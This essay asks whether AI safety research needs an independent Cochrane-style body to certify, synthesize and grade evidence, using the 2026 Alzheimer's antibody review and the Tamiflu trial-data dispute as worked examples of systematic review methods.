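# Whether AI safety needs a Cochrane-style body to grade and synthesize findings

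## What a Cochrane-style body would do for AI safety

Cochrane is an international non-profit network of researchers that reviews medical studies and publishes their combined findings. It was founded in 1993 and named after Archie Cochrane, a British epidemiologist. Cochrane describes itself as independent, with volunteers from the health professions preparing the reviews, editorial teams overseeing them, and an elected Governing Board directing the organisation. It is a registered charity in the United Kingdom.

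AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, has no organisation of this kind. A "Cochrane for AI safety" would be a permanent body outside the companies that build AI models. It would gather the research on a safety question, check it by fixed methods and publish a rating of how much people should trust the answer. The idea is appealing because the companies that train the most capable models also produce much of the evidence about whether those models are safe.

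Cochrane's work reaches most patients through the guidelines their doctors follow. Everydrop's *Cochrane*, a charity profile from May 2026, reports more than 12,150 reviews and 731 citations across 106 guidelines from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on treatment. These third-party counts give only a rough sense of scale, but they suggest it is large. A body for AI safety would presumably aim to serve the same kind of reader, someone who has to write a rule and has no time to read the studies.

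### How medicine grades its evidence

Evidence synthesis combines all the studies on a question to establish what they show together. In a systematic review, the strict form of evidence synthesis, reviewers fix the question, the search, the rules for selecting studies and the analysis in advance, so that they cannot quietly drop a study after seeing its result. Cochrane's *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* says these methods are meant to reduce selective reporting and bias by researchers.

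Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, a statistical average of the studies' results that gives more weight to more precise studies. In the simplest version, each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved its result). Suppose one trial finds that a drug lowers a symptom score by 10 points, with a standard error of 2, and another finds a drop of 4 points, with a standard error of 4. The weights are 1/4 and 1/16, and the pooled result is (10 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/16) ÷ (1/4 + 1/16) = 8.8 points. A plain average would have given 7. This calculation doesn't account for the quality of either trial, so reviewers need a second tool.

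GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a tool reviewers use to rate the certainty of evidence, meaning how confident they are that the true effect is close to the estimate. *What is GRADE?*, by Reed Siemieniuk and Gordon Guyatt in BMJ Best Practice, reports that more than 100 organisations endorse it. Of its four ratings, "high" means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate, "moderate" means it is probably close, "low" means it might be markedly different, and "very low" means it is probably markedly different.

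Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, where nobody assigned the treatment by lot, starts at low. Reviewers can then take off one or two levels for each of five reasons:

- **Risk of bias:** flaws in the design or conduct of the studies may have distorted their results.
- **Imprecision:** the plausible range is so wide that the right decision would differ between its two ends.
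- **Inconsistency:** the studies' results differ a good deal from one another.
- **Indirectness:** the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from the ones that matter for the decision.
- **Publication bias:** studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed out of print.

A single review can give different certainty ratings to different outcomes. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, uses a review of compression stockings on long flights as an example. Stockings cut the risk of symptomless clots in the deep veins to about a tenth, across 2,637 people in nine studies, and the reviewers rated that evidence high. They rated the evidence on clots in the surface veins moderate, because the data were also consistent with no effect. Stockings lowered the average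 swelling score by 4.7 points on a scale of 0 to 10. That effect is large, but size is separate from certainty, and the reviewers rated the evidence low because the researchers had used an unvalidated measure and had not blinded it to who wore stockings.

Two competent people can apply GRADE to the same studies and reach different ratings, as BMJ Best Practice acknowledges. But GRADE requires them to show their reasons, so a reader who disagrees with a rating can find the step they disagree with.

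### What the evidence about AI models looks like

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The cutoff for "frontier" is partly a matter of convention. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) adopts two legal thresholds for training computation, 10²⁵ arithmetic operations from the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ from a California law. It also includes models of any size for which researchers present evidence of dangerous capabilities.

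When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, its own report on the model's tests and safeguards. Other evidence comes from preprints (papers posted before peer review), specialist forums, and third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test models or examine a developer's evidence. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run tests. Even a reader interested in a single year therefore has many places to look. For the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, volunteers went through every alignment preprint on the arXiv server, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, and collected about 800 links. (Alignment is the problem of keeping an AI system's goals and behaviour acceptable to people.) They say they spent about two hours on each entry and were specialists in almost none of the material.

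Two AI studies that seem to measure the same thing often don't, which is a bigger problem than the volume of studies, since medicine has more. Trials of a heart drug can all count deaths, but studies of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, can use different prompts and different judges of what counts as success. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Chouldechova and others which found that these measurement choices often explain the reported differences more than the quality of the attacks does. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes the same criticism of evaluations of whole models, where the verdict can change with the risk categories, benchmarks and tasks that testers pick.

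To check a claim such as "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", a researcher needs the prompts, the exact version of the model, and the rules for deciding what counted as a refusal. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that developers typically withhold the prompts and the instructions to the raters. When the claim is that outside testers found no dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons, developers almost never publish the test protocol or the reason for the threshold. There are good security reasons for some of this, but it leaves the public least able to check the claims with the highest stakes.

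They use Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as their example, which is fair because they consider it an example of the most cooperative disclosure currently available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British bodies, one of them the AI Security Institute, published independent evaluations. But key parts of the risk assessment remained redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety-relevant results.

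Independent checking also seems rare in academic work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limits. The sample is small and only one person coded it. The confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check extends to 27.8%, which would still be a minority.

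### Three jobs under one name

Suppose a system card contains the 94% figure, and a government wants to know whether the training method behind it works. Evidence certification means deciding whether this one number is credible enough to use. Synthesis means finding every other test of the same method and working out what they show together. Grading means rating that combined answer as high, moderate, low or very low. "A Cochrane for AI safety" combines all three tasks, though an organisation could easily do only one. None of them certifies that a model is safe.

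The best-known statement of the gap is a July 2025 article in the journal Science, in which the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and nineteen co-authors argued that both the certification and the synthesis of evidence are "nascent" for AI. They wrote that mature policy fields have dedicated systems for deciding what is credible, such as GRADE, or at least a stand-in such as peer review. They also warned that fields disagree about what counts as evidence. In health policy it mostly means trials and observational data, while economists also accept theory and forecasts. AI policy would have to settle that question before it could grade anything. GRADE is a slightly inaccurate example, since it rates a whole body of evidence and so comes after synthesis, but the article's conclusion is right for all three jobs.

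Later that year, in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) found a "complete void" in how experts form a consensus on AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, take the lead. Building consensus is yet another task, separate from reviewing evidence, since Cochrane reviewers can report that the evidence is poor without asking whether the profession agrees.

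Parts of this work have begun. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) used methods from evidence synthesis to collect proposed safeguards from public frameworks into a database and sort them by type. A government can use the database to see which safeguards people have proposed, but not whether they work, which a systematic review would assess.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for exactly this body, one that would do all three jobs for AI safety on Cochrane's model. The nearest proposals each take a piece:

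- Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to make authors list their safety claims and show the supporting material, in public or to a confidential panel. An author who can do neither could no longer use the claim to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. This is close to certification, but it covers only papers that come to the conference.
- Navaie offers a code of eight principles with a score of 0 to 2 for each. He says expressly that it does not certify any AI system as safe. The aim is research that others can audit.
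- About 400 scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among them, called on 13 October 2026 for an international body on advanced AI with cyber capabilities, as Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) relates. It would set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Reviewing research is not part of the plan.

### The case for and the case against

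The best argument for such a body is that frontier developers run many of the tests on their own products. BMJ Best Practice notes that publication bias is more common where industry funds most of the published studies. Even reviewers who are meant to be independent have trouble avoiding developers' evidence. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI warned in its first report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel then relied heavily on developers' evidence for its own claims about what AI can do, and did not explain how it corrected for that. Reviewers working under published grading rules would have to explain how they made that correction.

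Governments are already making decisions about AI. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, likens their position to regulating road safety without crash tests or agreed speed limits. She adds that existing efforts to synthesize the science have mostly worked in isolation from one another.

This argument requires two conditions. Reviewers must have access to what developers withhold, a problem Cochrane's reviewers faced with the flu drug Tamiflu, when the manufacturer held the data. There must also be enough people who understand the tests well and don't depend on a developer for pay or access. Can either condition be met in AI?

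The obvious objection to such a body is that it would be too slow. Cochrane's *Reimagining evidence synthesis for a changing world* concedes that static publications cannot keep up with what decision-makers need. In The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, Ella Flemyng, who heads editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, says the present way of doing reviews is "not sustainable going forward." Keeping up is harder in AI safety than in medicine, because a pill stays the same during a review, while a developer may have replaced its model before the review comes out. A living review, which reviewers update as new studies appear, would help, but it is unclear whether it would help enough.

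A harder objection is that GRADE suits comparisons, such as stockings against no stockings, while a safety claim is often that something will not happen, even when people try to make it happen. Navaie argues that average results are little evidence for such a claim. Nobody died among the 2,821 travellers in the stockings review, but by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of people) that result alone is still compatible with a death rate as high as about 1 in 940. Nobody would accept that bound for an AI failure that could kill thousands. Ordinary machine-learning comparisons also do badly under GRADE. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of how AI systems assign inputs to different components, adapted GRADE and rated the evidence for every claim that one family of methods beats another as low or very low certainty, partly because researchers had chosen their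 own baselines.

An honest body might rate the certainty of evidence "very low" on most of the questions that matter, and that could do harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that appeals to evidence-based policy have long served to delay regulation and protect industry, with fossil fuels around 1985 as one example. A minister who wants to wait could cite the rating as a reason. That would be a misreading, since low certainty means the risk could be larger than estimated as well as smaller, but the graders could not prevent it. The paper also calls for regulators to actively seek evidence, and sets out 15 goals for doing so. I think the most serious doubt about a grading body is whether it would speed up that search or become an excuse for inaction.

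A Cochrane-style body would also need agreed standards. *Review AI Alignment posts*, an older LessWrong forum post, reported that many people in alignment wanted more of a review process but hesitated to build anything official and central. The field was still "preparadigmatic", meaning that its researchers did not yet share a basic framework, which made common standards of quality hard to write. One of the people named in the post replied with mixed feelings. The commenter thought the outcome would depend on who the reviewers were, how much time they spent and what they got for it, and tentatively expected that the reviews would not be good if the forum simply extended its existing review.

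## How a Cochrane review is made: the 2026 review of Alzheimer's antibodies

On 16 April 2026, Cochrane published *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues, 2026), a review of whether a family of drugs for early Alzheimer's disease helps patients. The review shows how Cochrane's methods work step by step, and how a team can follow all of them and still end up in a bitter dispute.

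People with Alzheimer's have clumps of a protein called amyloid beta in their brains. The drugs are antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that bind to amyloid so that the body can remove it. Researchers hope that removing it slows the decline. Regulators have fully approved two of the drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, but most of the others failed.

### From the question to a list of studies

The reviewers first define the question, which has four parts: the patients, the treatment, the comparison, and the outcomes. Here the patients had mild dementia due to Alzheimer's, or mild cognitive impairment, meaning problems with memory and thinking that don't yet disrupt everyday life. The treatment was any of nine named antibodies, and the comparison was a placebo or no treatment. The outcomes included thinking ability, severity of dementia, ability to manage daily tasks, brain swelling and bleeding,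 and death. The review included only randomised trials of at least 12 months, because the disease progresses slowly.

This step settled most of what followed. Tijms, van Harten and colleagues, who are critics of the review, point out in *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease* (2026) that Cochrane's own handbook calls the choice of focus the "first and most important decision" in a review. By treating nine drugs as one treatment, the reviewers had already decided that their main result would be an average across drugs.

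The next step is to write the protocol, which is the plan for the review. The team registered theirs in 2025 with PROSPERO, a public register of planned reviews, so anyone can compare the plan with what they went on to do. Registration makes it hard to change the plan unnoticed, but it doesn't ensure that the plan is good.

The team then searched three databases of medical research and two registries of clinical trials, and checked the reference lists of the papers they found. The registries matter because a company may register a trial and never publish the result. The team last searched on 7 August 2025.

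A search returns many more records than a review needs, so the reviewers have to screen them. Normally two people do this separately and a third settles their disagreements, which guards against one person's carelessness or preferences. For example, *Anti-Amyloid Antibodies in the Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease*, a different team's review of earlier reviews on the same drugs, found 613 records, or 423 without duplicates. Two authors screened those, a third resolved the differences, and they kept 11.

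Nonino and colleagues included 17 trials with 20,342 participants. Seven of the nine drugs had at least one eligible trial, and drug companies had funded all 17. *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*, by another team, addressed a narrower question and included only late-stage trials in patients who had tested positive for amyloid. It started with 1,247 records and ended with six comparisons covering four drugs.

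### Extracting the data and judging the bias

For each trial, reviewers record how many people were in each group, how much their scores changed, how widely the scores varied, and how many people came to harm. Two reviewers again do this separately to catch errors that one would miss.

The trials used different versions of the same tests, so the reviewers used a common unit, the standardised mean difference. This is the difference between the drug group's average score and the placebo group's, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients' scores vary). On a test where high scores are bad, a result of −0.11 means that patients on the drug did better on average by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

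Reviewers can only extract what the trials measured and reported, and not every trial used every test. Santos and da Silva (2026), who had no part in the review, calculate in their appraisal, *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer’s disease*, that the main result on thinking ability uses data from 49% of the participants and the one on dementia severity from 40%.

The team then rated the risk of bias for each important outcome with RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for randomised trials. They rated the risk as low for deaths and serious adverse events. For the benefits they had "some concerns", mostly because the drugs often cause brain swelling. A patient who learns that a scan shows swelling can guess that the infusion wasn't a placebo, and that guess could affect how the patient, or the doctor scoring the test, behaves. Santos and da Silva make the fair point that nobody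 knows how large this bias is or whether it makes the drugs look better or worse.

The reviewers did not discount a trial just because a company had funded it. They gave some of the evidence GRADE's highest rating, although all of it came from industry-funded trials.

### Pooling, with two invented studies

The next step is the meta-analysis. Two invented studies show what happens to the average when results disagree. Suppose Study A finds an effect of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.10, and Study B finds 0.10 with a standard error of 0.20. The usual weighting by precision gives:

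- Weight of A = 1 ÷ 0.10² = 100
- Weight of B = 1 ÷ 0.20² = 25
- Pooled effect = (100 × 0.40 + 25 × 0.10) ÷ 125 = 0.34
- Standard error of the pooled effect = 1 ÷ √125 = 0.09

The pooled standard error is smaller than either study's, which is the main benefit of pooling. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.16 to 0.52.

But A and B disagree, and reviewers need to know whether chance could explain the difference. They square each study's distance from the pooled effect, multiply it by the study's weight and add the results: 100 × 0.06² + 25 × 0.24² = 1.80. If both studies were measuring the same true effect, chance alone would produce a total of about 1 (the number of studies minus one). The excess is 0.80, or about 44% of the total. This percentage is I-squared, the share of the variation between studies beyond what chance would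 be expected to produce. It is very rough with only two studies.

The disagreement changes what 0.34 means. If A and B tested the same drug on similar patients, 0.34 is the best available estimate of one true effect, and the more precise study should get more weight. If A tested a good drug and B a poor one, 0.34 is too low for A's drug and too high for B's, and it would have been different if either company had enrolled more patients.

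Reviewers can partly allow for this with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effects differ from study to study and estimates their average. One standard method estimates their variance at 0.02 here. Adding 0.02 to each squared standard error changes the weights to about 33 and 17, so B now counts for a third of the total rather than a fifth. The pooled effect falls to 0.30, and the interval widens to between 0.02 and 0.58. The wider interval reflects the uncertainty better, but the pooled effect is still an average over two drugs, while a patient takes only one of them.

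### The results and their ratings

Nonino and colleagues used a random-effects model. The table gives their main results at 18 months with the GRADE rating for each. A negative number favours the drug on the first two tests, and a positive number favours it on the three tests of daily function.

| Outcome at 18 months | Drug compared with placebo (95% interval) | Trials; people | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
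| Thinking ability (ADAS-Cog) | −0.11 (−0.16 to −0.06) | 13; 9,895 | Moderate |
| Dementia severity (CDR-SB) | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.00) | 9; 8,053 | Low |
| Daily function (ADCS-ADL) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 3; 3,478 | Moderate |
| Daily function (ADCS-iADL) | 0.21 (0.10 to 0.32) | 1; 1,252 | Low |
| Daily function (ADCS-ADL-MCI) | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.33) | 4; 2,802 | Low |
| Brain swelling on a scan | 107 more per 1,000 (77 to 148 more) | 11; 13,595 | Moderate |
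| Brain swelling with symptoms | 29 more per 1,000 (22 to 38 more) | 2; 3,522 | Moderate |
| Brain bleeding with symptoms | 4 more per 1,000 (1 fewer to 31 more) | 1; 1,795 | Moderate |
| Serious adverse events | 6 more per 1,000 (10 fewer to 26 more) | 9; 11,904 | High |
| Death from any cause | 2 more per 1,000 (3 fewer to 11 more) | 7; 9,733 | High |

The review concluded that the antibodies' effect on thinking and dementia severity is trivial, and that their effect on daily function is "small at best". It also concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to bring meaningful benefit, and that researchers should turn to other mechanisms.

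"Trivial" is a judgement about the size of the effect. The interval for thinking ability excludes zero, so the drugs probably have some effect. The reviewers converted −0.11 into about 0.85 points on the ADAS-Cog test and compared that with the smallest change that matters to patients. Santos and da Silva cite estimates of that change of 2 to 3 points in mild cognitive impairment and 3 points in mild dementia, while the review used 4 points at the dementia stage. Santos and da Silva object that the conversion depends on which standard deviation the reviewers choose. They are right, but the alternatives they try give results between 0.66 and 0.99 points, still well below 2.

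Santos and da Silva's complaints about two of the ratings are more convincing. The reviewers rated the evidence on deaths as high, yet the result is compatible with anything from a 26% fall in deaths to an 86% rise. The range looks narrower in absolute terms, from 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 11 more, but 11 extra deaths per 1,000 would matter a great deal for a drug with a trivial benefit. The evidence on bleeding with symptoms comes from a single trial, with a risk between 0.61 and 14.81 times that on placebo. Santos and da Silva would rate that evidence low rather than moderate, and it is hard to disagree. They could make this argument only because the reviewers had published the intervals next to the ratings.

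### Editorial check and publication

Cochrane's editors check each review before it is published. Two of this review's eleven authors, Francesco Nonino and Graziella Filippini, are senior editors of the database that published it. They declared that they took no part in the editorial process. Recusal is the normal remedy, but it still left the editors judging the work of colleagues.

The publicity, which is presumably how most people heard about the review, may have been the least careful part of the process. Cochrane's press release, *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*, described the effects on cognitive decline and dementia severity as "absent or trivial". "Absent" is hard to reconcile with the result for thinking ability, whose confidence interval excludes zero. The release also quoted Nonino on a "convincing body of evidence" and left out the low rating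 for the evidence on dementia severity.

### The dispute over the average

The review quickly drew criticism. Eisai, which makes lecanemab, called the analysis "scientifically deeply flawed" for combining failed antibodies with effective, approved ones, according to Newsmax's *Alzheimer's Drugs Provide No Meaningful Benefit* (2026). The Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, asked Cochrane to withdraw the review, according to Fox News' *Alzheimer’s drugs slammed as ‘ineffective’ in major review, but critics push back*. In July, a large international group made a milder request in *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws* (Snyder, Tampi and colleagues, 2026), asking the editors to consider a formal response or a correction of the press materials.

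Only two of the 17 trials tested lecanemab or donanemab. Three tested aducanumab, which left the market in 2024, and the other twelve tested four drugs that no regulator has approved. In *Class-level aggregation obscures clinically relevant heterogeneity in anti-amyloid antibody trials*, Frederiksen, Boada and colleagues (2026) argue that these drugs belong to different generations of treatment. Trials of the early drugs used lower doses and did not always confirm that patients had amyloid in their brains. The later drugs target clumped amyloid, and their trials used higher doses and enrolled patients with confirmed amyloid. They say that averaging the two groups makes the current drugs look worse than they are, and they too wanted Cochrane to consider withdrawing the review.

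The statistics give this objection some support. Tijms and colleagues note that I-squared for dementia severity was 67%, well above the 44% in the invented example and in the range Cochrane's handbook calls substantial. The handbook warns that quoting an average can mislead when studies disagree this much. The reviewers themselves declined to pool the three trials that counted any brain bleeding on a scan, where I-squared was 81%. But Santos and da Silva observe that critics who think the antibodies differ too much to average their benefits should also object to averaging their harms.

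In October 2026 Cochrane published *Letter to the editor* (Van Weehaeghe, Varrone and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the objection on behalf of the European Association of Nuclear Medicine, along with a reply from the review team. The team had a good answer. They had also analysed each of the seven drugs separately, and the average effect of every one fell below the threshold for a difference that patients would notice. They added that two of the unsuccessful drugs, gantenerumab and aducanumab, had also removed amyloid, so the drugs don't divide cleanly into old ones that failed to clear it and new ones that succeeded.

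The trials of the two approved drugs support the authors on this. On the scale for dementia severity, the smallest important change is about 1 point in mild cognitive impairment and 2 in mild dementia. Santos and da Silva give a difference from placebo of 0.45 points for lecanemab and 0.67 for donanemab, while the class average works out at about 0.29. The average therefore understated the effect of the approved drugs by a third or more, but both drugs still fall short of the smallest important change. The average also understated the harm from donanemab, which caused brain swelling in 24.0% of the people who took it, against 11.9% across the class.

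The review's claim that removing amyloid doesn't help has weaker support. Four of the seven drugs removed no amyloid or removed it incompletely, and the reviewers did not analyse the strong removers as a group, so the average can't show what happens when a drug does clear amyloid. In their reply to Van Weehaeghe and colleagues, the reviewers cited a 2021 analysis of 14 trials that found no clear link between removal and benefit, but that analysis used data from before the main lecanemab and donanemab trials. Santos and da Silva report that the same research group has since updated the analysis and now estimates a benefit of about 0.06 points in dementia severity for every 10 units of amyloid removed. Donanemab removed 88 units, which would mean a benefit of roughly half a point. This suggests that removing amyloid has a real but small effect.

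Frederiksen and colleagues also object to the thresholds, which they say come from a handful of studies and depend on the patients in them. They add that staff at the European Medicines Agency did not think a threshold alone could decide the matter. Regulators have disagreed about the drugs too. The European agency first rejected both, then allowed them for a restricted group of patients. NICE's draft guidance of June 2025 recommended neither for routine use in England, and an appeal has since reopened the question.

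The critics say that 18 months may be too short for a benefit to appear. The authors agree that the long-term effects are unknown, but they blame the design of the trials and refuse to rely on follow-up without a control group. That refusal is a little too sweeping, because although everyone in the companies' extension studies eventually got the drug, whether they started early or late was still random. People who started lecanemab early worsened more slowly over 36 months than people who started late. These are exploratory analyses by the manufacturers with many patients missing, so they deserve a low rating, but they should still carry some weight.

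Many of the critics have financial ties to the manufacturers. Two signatories of the October letter declare payments or advisory roles involving both Eisai and Eli Lilly, which makes donanemab. The review's authors declare no commercial interests. The critics' ties are a reason to check their argument carefully, but they don't refute it. Lasserson and Sarkar (2026) say the same about criticism in general in *Competing values, conflicting views*, the editorial that accompanied the exchange. As Cochrane's editors, they stand by the review, which they call robust and independent. Santos and da Silva defend much of the review, but their view of its claim about amyloid is similar to the critics'.

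An average over several generations of AI models would face the same objection. If reviewers pooled tests of one safeguard on models from 2023 and 2026, the result might not describe any model still in use, and the developer of the newest model would point this out. The reviewers could prepare by specifying in their protocol that they will report each generation separately. The Alzheimer's reviewers could answer this objection because the results for all seven drugs fell on the same side of the threshold. If a safeguard worked on old models but failed on new ones, or the reverse, the pooled figure would be nearly useless, and readers would have to rely on the separate results.

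### How long it took and how many people

The review has eleven named authors, not counting the editors or anyone else who commented on drafts. The eleven include practising neurologists, specialists in review methods and someone from a medical library, and most are at Italian institutions. An Italian regional government paid for part of the work, and the Italian health ministry supported the publication.

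The review was published 36 weeks after the last search. The whole project took longer, because the team first had to write the protocol and build the search. They registered the protocol in 2025, so registration to publication took at most about fifteen and a half months. These figures come from a single review of 17 trials, and a narrower question would presumably need fewer people.

Much of the work is dull. The narrower review of the same drugs involved screening 935 titles and abstracts after duplicates were removed. If two people each spent one minute on every record, screening would take about 31 hours of work in total, before anyone read a full paper. Faster forms of review exist, and Cochrane is also testing AI tools in reviews already under way. It expects the first findings from those tests later in 2026.

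The delay is a drawback even in a field as slow as Alzheimer's research. When the review came out, its evidence was already more than eight months old. Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, lists six studies still in progress and says their results could change the review's conclusions.

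## The Tamiflu review and data held by the manufacturer

The argument over the Alzheimer's review was mostly about how to average results that both sides could read. In 2009 another Cochrane team discovered that Cochrane had endorsed oseltamivir, which the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu to treat and prevent influenza, based largely on trials its reviewers had never seen in full. The team needed about four years to get the full trial reports, and researchers kept arguing afterward about what the trials showed.

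### One analysis behind many claims

*Impact of oseltamivir treatment on influenza-related lower respiratory tract complications and hospitalizations* (Kaiser et al., 2003) pooled ten placebo-controlled trials with 3,564 patients. Among those with confirmed influenza, 4.6% of patients on Tamiflu developed a chest complication that led to antibiotics, against 10.3% on placebo, a reduction of 55%. The rate of hospital admission was 59% lower, but this was based on only 9 admissions among 1,350 people on the drug and 18 among 1,063 on placebo. Roche had sponsored all ten trials and funded the analysis. Four of the six authors worked for Roche, and a fifth was its paid consultant.

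Governments were then starting to stockpile the drug in case of a pandemic. *Multisystem failure* (Jefferson and Doshi, 2014) recounts that British and American plans from 2005 both stated that treatment would cut hospital admissions by about half. Both men worked on the later Cochrane review, so this is one side's account. By 2009 the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth.

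In January 2006 a Cochrane review also concluded that Tamiflu reduces complications such as pneumonia. The reviewers had included the Kaiser analysis in their meta-analysis, and their conclusion depended on it, so the review was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, had reached a different view years earlier. It had the full trial reports and required the label to state that Tamiflu "has not been shown to prevent such complications", meaning serious bacterial infections. In 2000 it told Roche that promotional material claiming a 45% reduction in secondary infections was "false or misleading". The European Medicines Agency, which had only partial reports, came to the opposite conclusion. The American label was public, so the Cochrane reviewers could have noticed the conflict in 2006, but reviewers at the time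 normally worked from journal articles.

### Hayashi's comment

When swine flu broke out in 2009, Britain's National Institute for Health Research commissioned an update of the review. Tom Jefferson, who led it, told his colleagues, "I expect no new effectiveness data" (Doshi 2009, *Neuraminidase inhibitors*). Two days later Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, sent Cochrane a comment on the existing review.

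*Complications* (Cohen, 2009) quotes Hayashi's criticism that the review's conclusion about complications came from the Kaiser analysis and that the reviewers had not checked it against raw data. Only two of the ten trials had been published in peer-reviewed journals. The rest existed as conference proceedings, abstracts and, in one case, "data on file" at Roche. In the two published trials, the difference in complications was not statistically significant, with an odds ratio of 1.81 in the drug's favour. In the other eight, which outsiders could not examine, the odds ratio was 4.37, so most of the effect came from those trials.

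Hayashi had done what Cochrane's authors, editors and peer reviewers had not, and he needed only the review's list of references.

### Four years of requests

The team first asked Kaiser and his co-authors for the data behind their analysis. They replied that they didn't have it and referred the team to Roche. Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have kept all the data secret and barred the reviewers from revealing that the agreement existed. The reviewers refused, because a systematic review has to show where its numbers come from.

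In December 2009 the team announced in the BMJ, a British medical journal, that it was no longer sure Tamiflu reduces complications. After a joint investigation, the BMJ and Channel 4 News reported that a ghostwriter had written up one of the published trials. The largest treatment trial had been published only as a conference abstract, which carried the name of a professor who did not recall being involved. Roche promised to release full study reports for the ten trials "within the coming days". It then sent 3,195 pages, but none of the reports was complete.

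Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, printed Roche's replies with their dates:

- **October 2009:** another group was already starting a similar analysis, and the request might conflict with it.
- **August 2010:** some of the reviewers were unlikely to be independent, and they had copied journalists into their emails.
- **January 2011:** the reviewers already had all the data they required.
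- **April 2011:** reviewing detailed information about medicines was the job of regulators.

Roche also asked to see the reviewers' analysis plan before it released reports on further trials, which the reviewers called a reasonable request. They sent the plan in December 2010 and still did not get the reports. Any one of Roche's successive reasons for withholding reports might have been sincere, but it is hard to believe that all of them were.

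The last reason was also weaker than it sounded. In 2011 the team used a freedom of information request to get more than 20,000 pages on 16 Tamiflu trials from the European Medicines Agency. The reports for all but one of these trials were incomplete too. The regulator had never received the full report for at least 15 trials, apparently because it had not asked for it.

In October 2012 the BMJ began publishing the correspondence in order on a website, including exchanges with the World Health Organization and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency (*Tamiflu open data campaign*, BMJ, 2012). The journal's editor, Fiona Godlee, also wrote to a member of Roche's board in *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data* (Godlee, 2012). Meanwhile GlaxoSmithKline, which makes the similar drug zanamivir, was opening its data to researchers who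 met certain conditions, according to CIDRAP's *BMJ renews pressure on Roche to release all Tamiflu trial data*. In 2013 GlaxoSmithKline dropped its demand for a contract and sent the team all 30 reports they had requested, and Roche then released 77.

### What a clinical study report contains

A clinical study report is the full account of one trial that a company prepares for drug regulators, and it can run to thousands of pages. Like a journal article, it has an introduction, methods, results and conclusions, but it also includes the trial's protocol, the statistical analysis plan, blank copies of the forms used to record each patient's progress, and long tables of results. It also contains certificates describing the ingredients and appearance of the drug and the placebo, which help a reviewer judge whether patients could have told them apart.

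Doshi and colleagues write that without these documents they would not have known how many trials Roche had run, or that serious adverse events had occurred in trials whose published articles reported none. They also needed the reports to check whether the analysis of patients with confirmed influenza was valid, a question that later became central to the dispute.

Evidence from other drugs suggests that Tamiflu wasn't unusual. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes an analysis of 16 drug assessments by IQWiG, the German institute that evaluates treatments. The assessors checked 12 items for each trial, such as how patients were randomised and what counted as the main outcome. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, entries in trial registries on 51% and journal articles on 46%. The assessors had 101 study reports and 192 journal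 articles, so they were not comparing exactly the same trials, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

A full report can also show that the information reviewers need never existed. None of the Tamiflu reports defined pneumonia or any other complication, and most trials relied on patients to report their own symptoms. At a meeting in 2013, Roche said of how its trials had recorded complications, "To be honest, we weren't that stringent at the time." Readers of the Kaiser analysis could not have seen these weaknesses, because it gave only a precise figure of 55%.

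### Two analyses of the same drug

The Cochrane team published its new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), in April 2014. It covered 46 trials of Tamiflu and zanamivir and drew on more than 160,000 pages of study reports. The team set journal articles aside and used only the study reports and regulators' documents.

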